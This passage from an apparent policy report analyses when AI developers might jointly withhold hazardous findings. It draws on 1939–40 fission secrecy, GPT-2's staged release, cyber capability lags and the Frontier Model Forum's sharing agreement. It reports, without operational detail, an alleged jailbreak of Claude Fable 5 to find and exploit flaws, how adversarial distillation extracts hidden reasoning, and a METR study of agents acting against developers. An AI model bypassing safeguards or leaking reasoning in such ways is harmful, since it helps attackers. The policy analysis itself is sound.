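Even a temporary silence gives defenders time to repair a flaw. In the first case, defenders who need three months have an 80% chance of finishing before anyone publishes. Those who need six months have a 66% chance, and those who need a year have a 51% chance. This assumes somebody is working on the repair. A firm that hides a flaw from both the public and everyone who could fix it gains very little from the delay, and an attacker may find the flaw meanwhile.

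All the inputs are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that rivals make the discovery independently and decide independently whether to publish it. Neither assumption is quite realistic. If the rivals all judged the finding identically, so that either all or none of them would publish, the chance of publication would level off at 20% instead of 67%. If a shared event, such as a new training technique, led all five to the finding at the same moment, the chance after one year would be 42%. Both kinds of correlation make secrecy safer than the table indicates. An existence disclosure makes secrecy less safe because it speeds up every rival at once. Secrecy is also less safe if silent firms reconsider every year, with some fixed chance of publishing each time, because the chance of publication then approaches 100% instead of leveling off.

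### Nuclear fission, 1939–40

In January 1939 physicists in New York heard that a uranium nucleus struck by a neutron can split. The military importance of this depended on how many neutrons, if any, the split released, because those neutrons might split other nuclei in a chain reaction. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about chain reactions for over five years. Weart writes that in 1935 Szilard had suggested that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his chain reaction would not work, which was true of the mechanisms he was then considering, and they found secrecy in science entirely alien.

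Szilard tried again with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who replied "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the danger was real and taking precautions. Both meant well but disagreed about how likely a chain reaction was, much as well-meaning firms might disagree about a test result.

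An accident at about this time showed that secrecy can itself reveal what a group is working on. A secretary at Columbia mistakenly opened a telegram from Paris that contained the words "Joliot's experiments secret". Szilard inferred that Frédéric Joliot's group must be working on fission, since he could think of little else that would require secrecy. He was right about the group, though partly by luck, because Joliot had probably not started those experiments at the time the telegram seemed to refer to. A competitor who notices that researchers in a busy field have suddenly stopped publishing can make the same kind of inference.

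On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot that physicists might need to stop publishing on the subject, and that he would send a cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, but he did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In March they published in *Nature* their finding that fission releases neutrons.

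The Columbia physicists had independently found the same thing by mid-March and sent their papers to the *Physical Review*. Szilard and Edward Teller then pressed Fermi to withhold them. Fermi hated the idea but said he would follow the majority, and he asked the journal to delay publication. When the French note appeared, he concluded there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible. He also thought the Americans could win Joliot over by staying silent, since Joliot would be sharing his results without seeing theirs.

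Meanwhile, Szilard's friends put together a surprisingly complete plan. Victor Weisskopf cabled Halban at the end of March, proposing that physicists send papers to journals as usual, to establish who discovered what first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised support, a rival group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers, and the organisers brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*. Niels Bohr doubted that the plan would work but went along with it, which left only the French still to agree.

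Joliot's group called the proposal "very reasonable" but too late, because an American news service had already reported on the Washington group's work. Szilard replied that the report was about a different, harmless effect, but the French answered that they would publish.

The French group had several reasons for refusing the pact. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and the group did not expect a bomb for many years, if ever. They could hardly believe that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact, particularly one promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees with no official standing. If others published first, the French might lose the credit and then the funding for their work on nuclear power. They also doubted that private copies circulating in four countries would stay out of German or Soviet hands. A competitor could give most of these reasons for refusing *any* voluntary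 pact. The doubt about the pact's promoters was easier to fix. Weart thinks the French might have found the scheme more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them about it.

On 22 April, *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two others wrote jointly to the War Office. The paper may also have encouraged the start of Soviet research. None of these readers could build a bomb from it, but they learned from it that the subject deserved a government's attention, which is the harm an existence disclosure does.

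One disclosure did not end all secrecy about fission. After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain withheld their fission research, while American journals went on printing it. Szilard began by asking the *Physical Review* to delay his own paper of February 1940, which concluded that a nuclear reactor would probably work. French, German and Soviet scientists reached a similar conclusion between June 1939 and February 1940, but Weart counts it among the discoveries that went unpublished.

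The most valuable secret came next, when Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and would therefore suit a reactor. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, and Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, the senior physicist who had earlier judged secrecy hopeless, then asked Fermi to keep it quiet, and he did. Later in 1940 German scientists measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never obtained enough of. Weart says that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Nobody can test that claim, but it gives a good reason to think that a secret can be worth keeping a year after a related one got out.

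In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published the first step towards making plutonium without realizing it had any connection to weapons, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who chaired a new subcommittee on uranium at the National Research Council, was already writing to journal editors with a voluntary plan. Editors would send him papers on fission before printing them, and his committee would pass the harmless ones and circulate the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. He expected the sensitive papers to be published eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission. The government took no part. An admiral had told the scientists in April that they could censor themselves if they wished.

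Breit had advantages that Szilard lacked in 1939. Physicists in the other main countries were already silent because of the war, so he had to persuade people in only one country. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor's office. Breit's plan also protected physicists' claims to have been first. France was collapsing as the letters went out, so few scientists still thought the danger remote. AI companies have no comparable editor, since each can post a result on its own website within minutes.

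### GPT-2, 2019

The best-known early attempt at restraint by an AI developer involved GPT-2, a model that is primitive by current standards but could write realistic paragraphs. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but did not release the full version, partly because it might help people produce fake news. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), written within days, described AI researchers as normally very open about sharing trained models. Howard reported that academic specialists in language had reacted mostly with hostility. Some said that the model was nothing special, and others that OpenAI was seeking publicity.

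OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe the purpose as allowing time between releases of increasingly large models to analyse their risks and benefits. The first version had 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and a later one had 774 million. OpenAI then planned to release the full model, with 1,558 million, within a few months, but said that malicious use of the 774-million version or findings from its research partners could change the plan. Neither changed the plan, and Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) reported the full release on 5 November, nine months after the announcement.

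In its final account, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but no actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not know about every threat, and that motivated groups could build such models without waiting for a release. OpenAI had published a paper about GPT-2 at the start, so outsiders knew more than that the model existed. The delayed release mainly affected people who would have used the finished model but couldn't train their own.

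The absence of misuse may mean that nine months of caution helped people prepare, or that GPT-2 was never dangerous enough for the delay to matter. The critics' complaint that the model was nothing special seems fairly strong in hindsight, at least about harm. But OpenAI did not know this in February, and staged release let it change course if the early versions caused trouble.

The case is more encouraging about whether other developers will follow an example of restraint. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence also used a staged release for its own language model, Grover. Its chief executive, Oren Etzioni, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded OpenAI's intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that OpenAI was creating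 one. One organisation can evidently copy another's restraint without a treaty, but this restraint was easy to accept because it lasted only months and both organisations could still publish papers and claim the credit.

### How quickly rivals catch up now

The 12-month average in the rediscovery model was an assumption. The closest real measurements are of capability lags, the time between one developer releasing a model with a certain level of skill and another matching it. They don't measure how long hazardous findings take to spread, but they give some idea of when a rival will be able to make the same finding.

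The shortest recent lag concerned hacking. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that it was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to Axios, Anthropic had estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber capabilities. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after the Mythos announcement, according to a model table from Epoch AI. In May, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that GPT-5.5 had completed the same attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

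OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.5 in 16 days, so both companies must have been approaching this level at the same time. Ten attempts per model are too few to rank the two, and the simulated network had no active defenders. By May, a newer version of Mythos had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, so Anthropic was still improving its model. Even so, the result is bad news for any firm that expects to be alone with a dangerous capability for a year.

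However, the capability did not become available to everyone when a second company developed it. Axios reported that OpenAI put strict guardrails on the public versions of its models and offered the less restricted ones only to vetted cyber defenders. Two companies had similar capabilities within weeks of each other, and both limited access. This resembles the case in the rediscovery model where a rival finds the same thing and keeps quiet, although OpenAI restricted use of a model rather than information about it.

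Open-weight models are further behind, and estimates of how far depend on what the testers measure. In May 2026 Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model available on each day since January with the history of the best closed models, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The average lag was four months, up from three in an earlier study of January 2023 to October 2025. The four-month figure generously counts an open model as caught up once it is no longer clearly worse statistically. Requiring its estimated score to be higher than the closed model's raises the lag to six months. The true gap could be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and leading closed developers don't always release their best models.

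In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models lagged closed models in cyber capabilities by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released in most of 2025. GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai and released in June, performed about as well on short tasks as closed models from February. On long simulated attacks, it performed about as well as a closed model from the previous November. AISI treated the second comparison as weaker evidence because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also warned that the result could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would soon match the large jumps made by Mythos and GPT-5.5. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) concluded that GLM-5.2 probably led open-weight models on cyber but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

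A single benchmark can understate how far a model lags the frontier, as Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, shows. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that GLM-5.3 had beaten leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI on a test of finding known vulnerabilities. In October, Epoch AI combined several cyber benchmarks and found that the model was six to seven months behind the leading closed models.

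If rivals took six months on average to reach a finding instead of 12, the chance of publication within a year in the first case of the table would rise from 49% to 61%. But one lag doesn't fit every kind of finding. A rival could discover a jailbreak tomorrow if it works on models the rival already has. To measure a dangerous capability, a rival needs a model with that capability and testers who think to look for it, which could take longer than the lag. To find a flaw in an encryption system, it may need both a capable model and a team that happens to use it on that system. The published lags are most useful for capability results and of little use for the others.

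### Developers outside the arrangement

An agreement among leading companies does not bind a developer that never joined it. Z.ai is a useful example because it responded to the risk. According to Axios, it judged GLM-5.3 good enough at exploiting flaws to justify delaying the public release of the weights for two weeks, while it strengthened its controls and gave selected security partners early access. It also acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary hold with the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require before organisations can use their models that are best at exploiting security flaws.

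Suppose closed developers withhold a finding for safety, and an open-weight developer reaches it six months later and waits two weeks before disclosing it. Defenders have then had about six months and two weeks to prepare, mostly because that developer was behind.

Openness also has benefits, which is one reason outsiders don't see themselves as defecting from anything. Z.ai claimed its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, and it offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Axios reported that when the AI platform Hugging Face was investigating a breach that involved OpenAI's models, guardrails prevented American frontier models from helping, so the company used GLM-5.2 instead. If Z.ai agreed to stop releasing weights, it would have to give up its business strategy, and defenders would lose real benefits.

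The rediscovery model gives a rough idea of how much an agreement is worth when one developer stays outside it. Suppose a sixth developer also takes 12 months on average to reach the finding but always publishes. If the original five rivals keep their 0.2 chance of publishing, the finding is public within a year 81% of the time. If all five agree to stay silent and keep their word, that falls to 63%, though publication is still certain eventually. The agreement increases the average time before publication from 7.4 months to 12. If the outsider takes six months on average, the increase is only from 4.4 months to 6.

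In the faster case, the gain of about seven weeks could be enough for a software company to ship a fix, though not for all its customers to install it. It would hardly help anyone replace a widely used encryption system or develop a vaccine.

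## The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement

In the rediscovery model, an agreement between rivals delays publication by making each less willing to publish. It is unclear whether the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, the main arrangement of this kind among AI developers, has that effect. Its members agreed to share certain safety and security information privately with each other. This can support joint withholding, since firms that know about the same finding can discuss whether to publish it and can fix the problem in the meantime. But no public document shows that members have promised to keep their own findings from the public.

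### From mandate to agreement

When the Frontier Model Forum launched in July 2023, its founders tasked it with setting up secure ways for companies, governments and others to share information about AI risks. On 28 March 2025, it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share such information with one another. According to its announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum had spent about a year working with members' technical experts and lawyers to define what competitors could share and to put legal protections in place.

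The Forum also ran some trial briefings before the signing. Anthropic had published several jailbreaks, and OpenAI had published reports on threats it had detected. The Forum helped notify researchers at the other firms and briefed them on the main lessons. It did not say whether those researchers heard before the public did, which would have given them a chance to protect their own models first. The trials involved findings that members chose to publish, so they showed that the Forum could get a warning to the right people at competing firms, which is much easier than getting six firms to keep a finding secret.

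Meserole, who runs the Forum, said in the announcement that "responsible disclosure" was core to its mission. In computer security, this phrase means telling whoever can fix a flaw before telling everyone else. The person who found the flaw usually publishes it eventually, so the tradition the Forum appeals to delays publication but doesn't normally prevent it.

### What members can share

The agreement covers three categories of information, all of which must concern risks specific to frontier AI.

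*Vulnerabilities* are flaws that could compromise a frontier model's safety, security or intended behaviour. The Forum's examples include jailbreaks, data poisoning and adversarial inputs (inputs designed to make a model misbehave). *Threats* are attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it. Members can share information about who might be responsible, how the attacks work and what technical traces attackers leave. *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons.

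These categories fit jailbreaks and capability results well, but other hazardous findings less well. The encryption discoveries of December 2026, for example, were weaknesses in cryptographic systems rather than in AI models. A member could perhaps share them as evidence of what its model can do, but the Forum's examples don't clearly include them. None of the categories covers training insights, though this probably matters little for secrecy, since companies already keep those to themselves.

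### What recipients can do with it

A firm that receives information from a competitor may use it in only nine ways, which the Forum listed in May 2026 in an issue brief, Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). They fall into four groups:

| Purpose | Permitted uses | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting and handling attacks | Threat detection; systems that monitor for misuse or unauthorised access; incident response plans | Safety and security purposes only |
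| Fixing weaknesses | Defences against known attacks; vulnerability checks; safer model development, for example by generating training data that addresses a known safety gap | Vulnerability checks only on the firm's own systems |
| Testing and research | Model evaluations; safety research | Evaluations only to identify and reduce safety and security risks |
| Setting internal rules | Policies, governance and compliance procedures | Must relate directly to AI safety and security |

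Six of the nine descriptions contain the words "solely", "only" or "limited to", so the Forum clearly wanted to prevent firms from using safety information to improve their products. For example, a firm that learns how a competitor got its model to perform unusually well at hacking may use the method to test its own model for the same danger, but not to sell a better coding assistant.

This restriction would be hard to enforce. The same method can serve both safety testing and product development, and an engineer who has read about it for a safety test can't forget it when she moves to a product team. Catching a violation would require seeing how a firm used the information it received, and the Forum has not described any such check.

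Publishing is not among the nine permitted uses. The closest is safety research, which includes enabling independent evaluations and so might let a recipient pass some material to outside testers. The Forum also describes the exchanges as confidential, so a recipient that posted a competitor's finding online would probably be breaking the agreement. But the list does not restrict what a firm does with its own information.

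The rules on publication matter a lot because sharing a finding increases the number of firms that hold it. In the six-firm example of the unilateralist's curse, a firm that tells the other five raises the chance of wrongful publication from 16% to 65% if each of them is free to publish. The chance stays at 16% if the recipients are not allowed to publish, and falls to 0.7% if all six act on their average estimate. Private sharing could make publication much more or much less likely, depending on terms the Forum has not made public.

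### Sharing, reporting and responding

In its May 2026 brief, the Forum also distinguishes between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, which it says people often confuse. Suppose a criminal uses a jailbroken model to attack a hospital's computers. The developer blocks the account and repairs the safeguard, which is incident response. It notifies a government authority, usually because a law requires it to, which is incident reporting. It also sends the jailbreak to other developers so they can check their own models, which is information sharing.

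Incident response happens in real time and mostly inside the affected company, though outside lawyers, forensic consultants or government agencies may help. Incident reporting is formal and goes one way, from the company to the authority. Once an event meets a set definition, the company must report it within a fixed period. Information sharing is continuous and goes in several directions, even when nothing has gone wrong.

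Many hazardous findings may never reach an authority as incident reports. If testers discover that an unreleased model can help with weapons work, nobody has yet misused the model, so whether the discovery counts as an incident depends on how the law defines one. The Forum argues that voluntary channels usually suit near misses and early warning signs better, because broad definitions of an incident would give authorities so many reports that the serious ones would be harder to find.

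The agreement covers only voluntary information sharing. In slides for a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on 14 May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum stated that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

### One finding's path through the system

Suppose that testers at one member firm discover that its unreleased model can guide a beginner through a difficult step of weapons work. The Forum's documents describe some of what would happen next, but they leave out much of what matters for secrecy:

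| Step | What the Forum has documented | What it has not documented |
|---|---|---|
| The firm decides whether the agreement covers the finding | Abilities related to biological, chemical and similar weapons are capabilities of concern | How strong the ability must be, and who settles doubtful cases |
| The firm decides whether to share | The agreement is voluntary | Whether signing it creates a duty to share anything |
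| The firm sends the finding | The Forum has protocols and secure systems for confidential exchange | Whether the firm sends a score, a summary or full transcripts, how soon it does so, and whether all five other members receive them |
| The other firms act on it | They may use it in the nine permitted ways | How anyone checks |
| A government learns of it | Developers can brief governments voluntarily, and in May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to share with them | Whether a recipient may pass on a competitor's finding |
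| Someone considers publishing | The exchange is confidential, and publishing is not a permitted use | Whether the original firm may publish, and whether a recipient may publish a result that it reproduced itself |

The question of who controls reproduced results would probably come up often. A firm that hears about a competitor's finding will naturally run similar tests on its own model, which is one of the main reasons for sharing. If its model has the same ability, the firm now has its own test results. The agreement might treat these as the competitor's confidential information, because the firm would not have known where to look without the warning. Or it might treat them as the firm's own, in which case one private message could leave five more firms free to publish within weeks.

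Sharing information with a government creates a different risk of disclosure, because governments sometimes have to release documents. In his June 2026 testimony, Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on when the public could obtain sensitive information that companies had voluntarily given to agencies. Without that guidance, a developer that wants to keep a finding secret has a reason to tell officials less.

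### Results and plans

The Frontier Model Forum published the first account of how the agreement worked in practice on 16 February 2026. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged information in all three categories, sharing security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and better safety protocols, and that this had supported their efforts to make their models safer. In May the Forum went further and claimed "concrete safety and security improvements" across member firms.

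These claims are plausible because jailbreaks often work on models from several companies, so one developer's collection gives another a list of things to test. But the claims come from an organisation that the firms fund, and it has not described any flaw that a member fixed because of a competitor's warning. It could presumably describe such a flaw once it was no longer dangerous.

The agreement's most specific result is guidance that members developed on how models should respond to dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity, along with test datasets. Dual-use prompts are requests that could come from either a legitimate user or an attacker. For example, a question about how to exploit a software flaw might come from someone whose job is to repair it. If one developer's model refuses such a question and another's answers it, attackers will use the second. The Forum said in February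 2026 that it hoped to share more about these resources later in the year, but in September its publication list still had no title on the subject.

The Forum also planned to pilot voluntary sharing beyond its six members, beginning with other frontier AI companies. That would reach some of the developers who could independently discover and disclose what the members withhold, but it would also give more firms the chance to leak. As of May, the Forum said it was still working on this, and it has not publicly named any new participant.

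Another plan is to circulate tools that would help the wider field but are too hazardous to publish. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes two projects, paid for by a research fund it manages, that show what such tools might look like. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, and its makers offer it to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. The other project produced about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons. When the report came out in December 2025, the dataset and research papers from this second project were waiting for a review of their information hazards. Holding them back for review is a clearer example of withholding than anything the Forum has said about its members' own findings, although the material came from grant recipients rather than the AI companies.

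The newest result is a framework for rating jailbreaks, which the Forum released as version 1.0 in November 2026. It covers only jailbreaks related to hacking. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, likened it to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that assessors score a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. The Forum argues that without a common method, companies may rate the same jailbreak differently and waste effort on minor ones. It invited public comments until 21 December 2026.

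The framework is meant to help companies decide what to fix first, and the announcement contains no rule about publication. But the framework could weaken the unilateralist's curse, which depends on well-meaning firms reaching different estimates of the same finding. If a shared scale halved the typical error in the six-firm example, the chance that at least one firm wrongly publishes would fall from 65% to about 13%. The score for ease of discovery could also help firms decide whether to keep a jailbreak secret, because secrecy achieves little if attackers will soon find it anyway.

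No one knows whether the scale makes estimates more accurate. The Forum plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings and whether those ratings reflect real differences in risk. The second test is more important, because six firms using the same flawed scale will agree on wrong ratings.

### Sharing information about model copying

The best-documented use of the Forum's channel is the joint effort by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google against adversarial distillation, the unauthorised copying of models through their answers. Bloomberg's April 2026 report on the effort, as carried by Hindustan Times, relied mostly on anonymous sources. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. FDD, a Washington national security think tank, wrote in *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) that the three firms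 "announced plans" for the effort on 6 April. That wording makes the effort sound more public than Bloomberg's account does.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 issue brief, *Adversarial Distillation*, explains how copying works. Developers usually hide most of the reasoning their models produce before answering, because it is excellent training material. A copier can try to extract this reasoning by asking the model to solve hard science problems step by step, correct the copier's own chain of reasoning, or grade an answer and explain every criterion. The copier then trains a cheaper model on thousands of these responses.

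Detection is difficult because ordinary customers do all of these things too. A company that sees only its own traffic may not recognise a customer that two competitors have already caught. Security companies regularly exchange details of attackers for the same reason. Information about copiers seems to fit the agreement's "threats" category, but neither the issue brief nor Bloomberg's report states whether the firms were sharing it under the 2025 agreement. Bloomberg's sources said the companies were sharing relatively little because they were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed.

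Stopping others from copying their models protects developers' profits as well as public safety. Meserole told Congress that state-linked hackers could use unsafeguarded copies against the United States, and that anyone could misuse the copies if whoever made them released them openly.

The Forum's definition of adversarial distillation mixes commercial damage with harm to safety. It describes the practice mainly as covert copying that often violates a developer's terms of use. By that standard, a company that copied a model without permission but added excellent safeguards would still be an adversary, even though it would do commercial damage but much less harm to safety.

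Meserole also claimed that any effort to secure American critical infrastructure would be ineffective without a parallel effort against adversarial distillation. That seems too strong, because a hospital that repairs its software is safer whether the attacker's model is a copy or an original. The three companies have not shown how much Chinese models' progress depends on copying, and Chinese developers would presumably keep advancing without it, though perhaps more slowly.

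If copying helps outsiders catch up, stopping it would make joint withholding more useful. In the rediscovery model, if five firms stay silent and one outsider always publishes, slowing the outsider's rediscovery from six months to 12 doubles how long the secret lasts on average. Nobody knows whether the Forum's efforts have had anything like that effect.

The case shows that fierce competitors can use the channel, but it is weak evidence that they would use it for other hazardous findings. A company gives up very little by warning competitors about someone copying models, and it benefits if they share similar warnings. But if it tells them about an alarming capability, it reveals how advanced its unreleased model is, and it may get nothing in return if it found the capability first.

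### What remains unknown

The Forum has not published the text of the agreement. Its public documents do not mention any penalty for a member that leaks a competitor's information or uses it to improve a product. They also do not mention a duty to share, so a firm that never contributed anything might still comply fully. The annual report has a page on information sharing, but neither it nor the later updates give the number of exchanges or of contributing firms. None of these documents contains a promise by any member to withhold its own findings.

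The private text may well contain some of these terms. Commercial contracts that involve confidential information usually provide some remedy for a leak, and lawyers for six large companies would probably have included one after a year of work on this agreement. A promise not to publish one's own findings would be a much bigger commitment, and the Forum has described the agreement many times without hinting at one. The safest reading is that members agreed to share information privately and that each still decides what to tell the public.

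Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reported that in 2026 researchers at one member, Amazon, had allegedly bypassed the safeguards on another member's model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and got it to identify software flaws and write code to exploit them. The US government responded with export controls on the model. Anthropic later announced in a post that the model was available again worldwide. The same post included an early draft of Anthropic's own scale for jailbreak severity, which it had worked on with partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving cyber defenders access to its models.

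Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the Forum, whose first example of something to share is a jailbreak. If the allegation is right, this was the kind of finding the agreement is for. But it isn't publicly known whether Amazon used the Forum's channel, or whether the agreement gave Anthropic any say over whom Amazon told. The episode shows how much a firm can lose when a competitor finds a weakness in its safeguards. That may make firms nervous about giving each other the means to look for one.

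### The case for a narrow, voluntary agreement

The Forum defends the agreement's narrow scope on practical grounds. It wants to connect engineers working on the same problem at different companies and give them information they can act on. A broader mandate could send them too many reports of no clear relevance, while urgent warnings might reach nobody because no one was responsible for receiving them. Meserole similarly urged Congress to favour useful signals over volume.

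The Forum argues that sharing should be voluntary because it depends on trust. Firms will share less if they fear that an admission will bring a fine or a lawsuit, or help a competitor. The Forum also warns that firms would have reason to say less if taking part in an exchange could trigger a legal duty to report. This argument is fairly convincing for safeguard flaws, since a company that expects punishment for every jailbreak it admits to will record fewer of them.

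Fear of being punished for candour doesn't explain why members have made no known promise about publication, because a company that agreed to keep a weapons-related finding out of its public reports would not expose itself to a regulator. There may be good reasons to avoid such a promise, including competition law and the public's interest in knowing what AI models can do.

Critics of voluntary disclosure doubt that companies will share enough without outside pressure. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that developers often give independent researchers no clear way to report a jailbreak to the right team. In the article's own case, reporting required personal contacts, which most researchers lack. The article also notes that Anthropic runs a closed programme for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons but a more open one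 for hacking. It attributes the difference to the pressure that followed the Fable 5 episode rather than to the severity of the risks.

The contrast may also exist because disclosures about biology are harder to reverse, so it makes sense to be more secretive about them. But the complaint about access is serious for the Forum, because its agreement covers only member firms. An independent researcher who finds a jailbreak can publish it as easily as a company can. If nobody at the model's developer answers her messages, publishing may be the only way to get the developer's attention.

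Independent oversight of the agreement also appears limited. The annual report lists six board members, one from each member firm, most of whom work in policy, governance or public affairs. The Forum's operating revenue, which has to cover all its work, was $3 million in its 2025 financial year. Meserole headed one of the existing channels when he advised Congress to strengthen them rather than create new ones. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan had called for a new centre for sharing and analysing information, partly to combat model copying.

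Building on existing relationships is probably faster, as he argued. But Congress has little basis for judging how well the Forum's channel works. The Forum could help by publishing how many exchanges took place each year, how many firms contributed, and how many flaws members fixed as a result. Those figures would be almost useless to an attacker.

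## Rules on what to publish and what to hold back

The Frontier Model Forum gives its members a private channel, but they still have to decide what to publish, what to send to competitors and what to keep inside one company. Deciding case by case is difficult because a firm can't ask its rivals to keep a finding quiet without telling them something about it.

### Agreeing on silence without revealing the secret

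Suppose a developer discovers that a simple change to its prompts makes a model far better at planning virus experiments, and it wants five competitors to keep quiet about the technique. If it describes the change, five more companies will know how to do it. They may also profit, since the same change could make their models better at ordinary science. If it gives only a vague warning, a competitor can't tell whether the warning covers the paper it is about to publish. Even a vague warning is an existence disclosure, because a competitor that hears "please publish nothing on prompting for virology" learns where to look.

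A developer asked to help withhold a rival's finding can't judge whether that makes sense until it knows the finding, and by then it is free to publish or use it. Economists describe a similar problem in the sale of information, where a buyer can't judge what a secret is worth before hearing it and has no reason to pay afterwards.

The rediscovery model gives a rough idea of how telling rivals about a finding affects the risk that it becomes public. In its first case, five rivals each take 12 months on average to reach the finding and then publish it with probability 0.2, so the chance that it is public after a year is 49%. If the first firm tells all five today, they decide today whether to publish, and the chance becomes 1 − (1 − q)^5, where q is each rival's chance of publishing after the warning. Telling them lowers the one-year risk only if q is below 0.2 × (1 − e^(−1)), or about 13%,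 and lowers the six-month risk only if q is below about 8%. In the long run, any q below 0.2 lowers the risk, since the rivals would have found the same thing anyway.

A firm should therefore warn rivals who are likely to listen, or who need the warning to fix something. It would do better still if it could make them more cautious without telling them anything. If a warning cuts q to 10%, the chance of publication is 41% immediately, whereas if a rule the firms adopted earlier has the same effect, the chance is 28% after a year and approaches 41% only later.

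### Ways round the problem

The simplest rule covers a whole class of findings before any firm has made one. For example, six firms could agree never to publish answer keys for tests of dangerous biology, without revealing anything about their results to one another. This works well for foreseeable hazards but badly for surprises, such as the encryption discoveries of December 2026, which might not have fitted any class the firms had thought to list. A firm that suddenly proposes a new class also reveals that it has found something.

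A firm can also announce that it has a hazardous finding without revealing the details. For example, it could say that it holds a sensitive result in virology and ask others to contact it before publishing in that area. To protect its claim to have been first, it could publish a cryptographic hash of its report, a short string that anyone with the report can compute. If the firm adds random text to the report before computing the hash, others can't use the hash to test guesses about the contents. When the firm releases the full report, readers can recompute the hash and confirm that the firm had the report when the hash was published. Journal submission dates served the same purpose in the fission physicists' plans.

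Cryptographers have developed methods that let two parties find the items their lists share without revealing the rest. Two developers could compare collections of jailbreak prompts this way. The basic methods find only exact matches, though, and two teams that discover the same dangerous capability will describe it in different words.

A trusted intermediary can recognise when two differently worded descriptions refer to the same finding, because it reads both. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, has come closest to this role. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that the models produce before they answer. The report covers all four companies and assesses the risk that AI agents working inside them would act against their developers'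 intentions. It states that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

That exercise was about risks from the companies' own agents, and METR's task did not include coordinating what they withheld. But an evaluator with this kind of access could notice that two firms hold the same hazardous finding and suggest that they talk. The drawback is that the evaluator would know several companies' secrets, which would make it an attractive target for thieves and would worry every company that gave it access.

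The remaining approach is to give the public an outline, trusted specialists more, and a handful of people the dangerous details. The Forum has developed this approach most fully for biology.

### The Forum's tiers for biology

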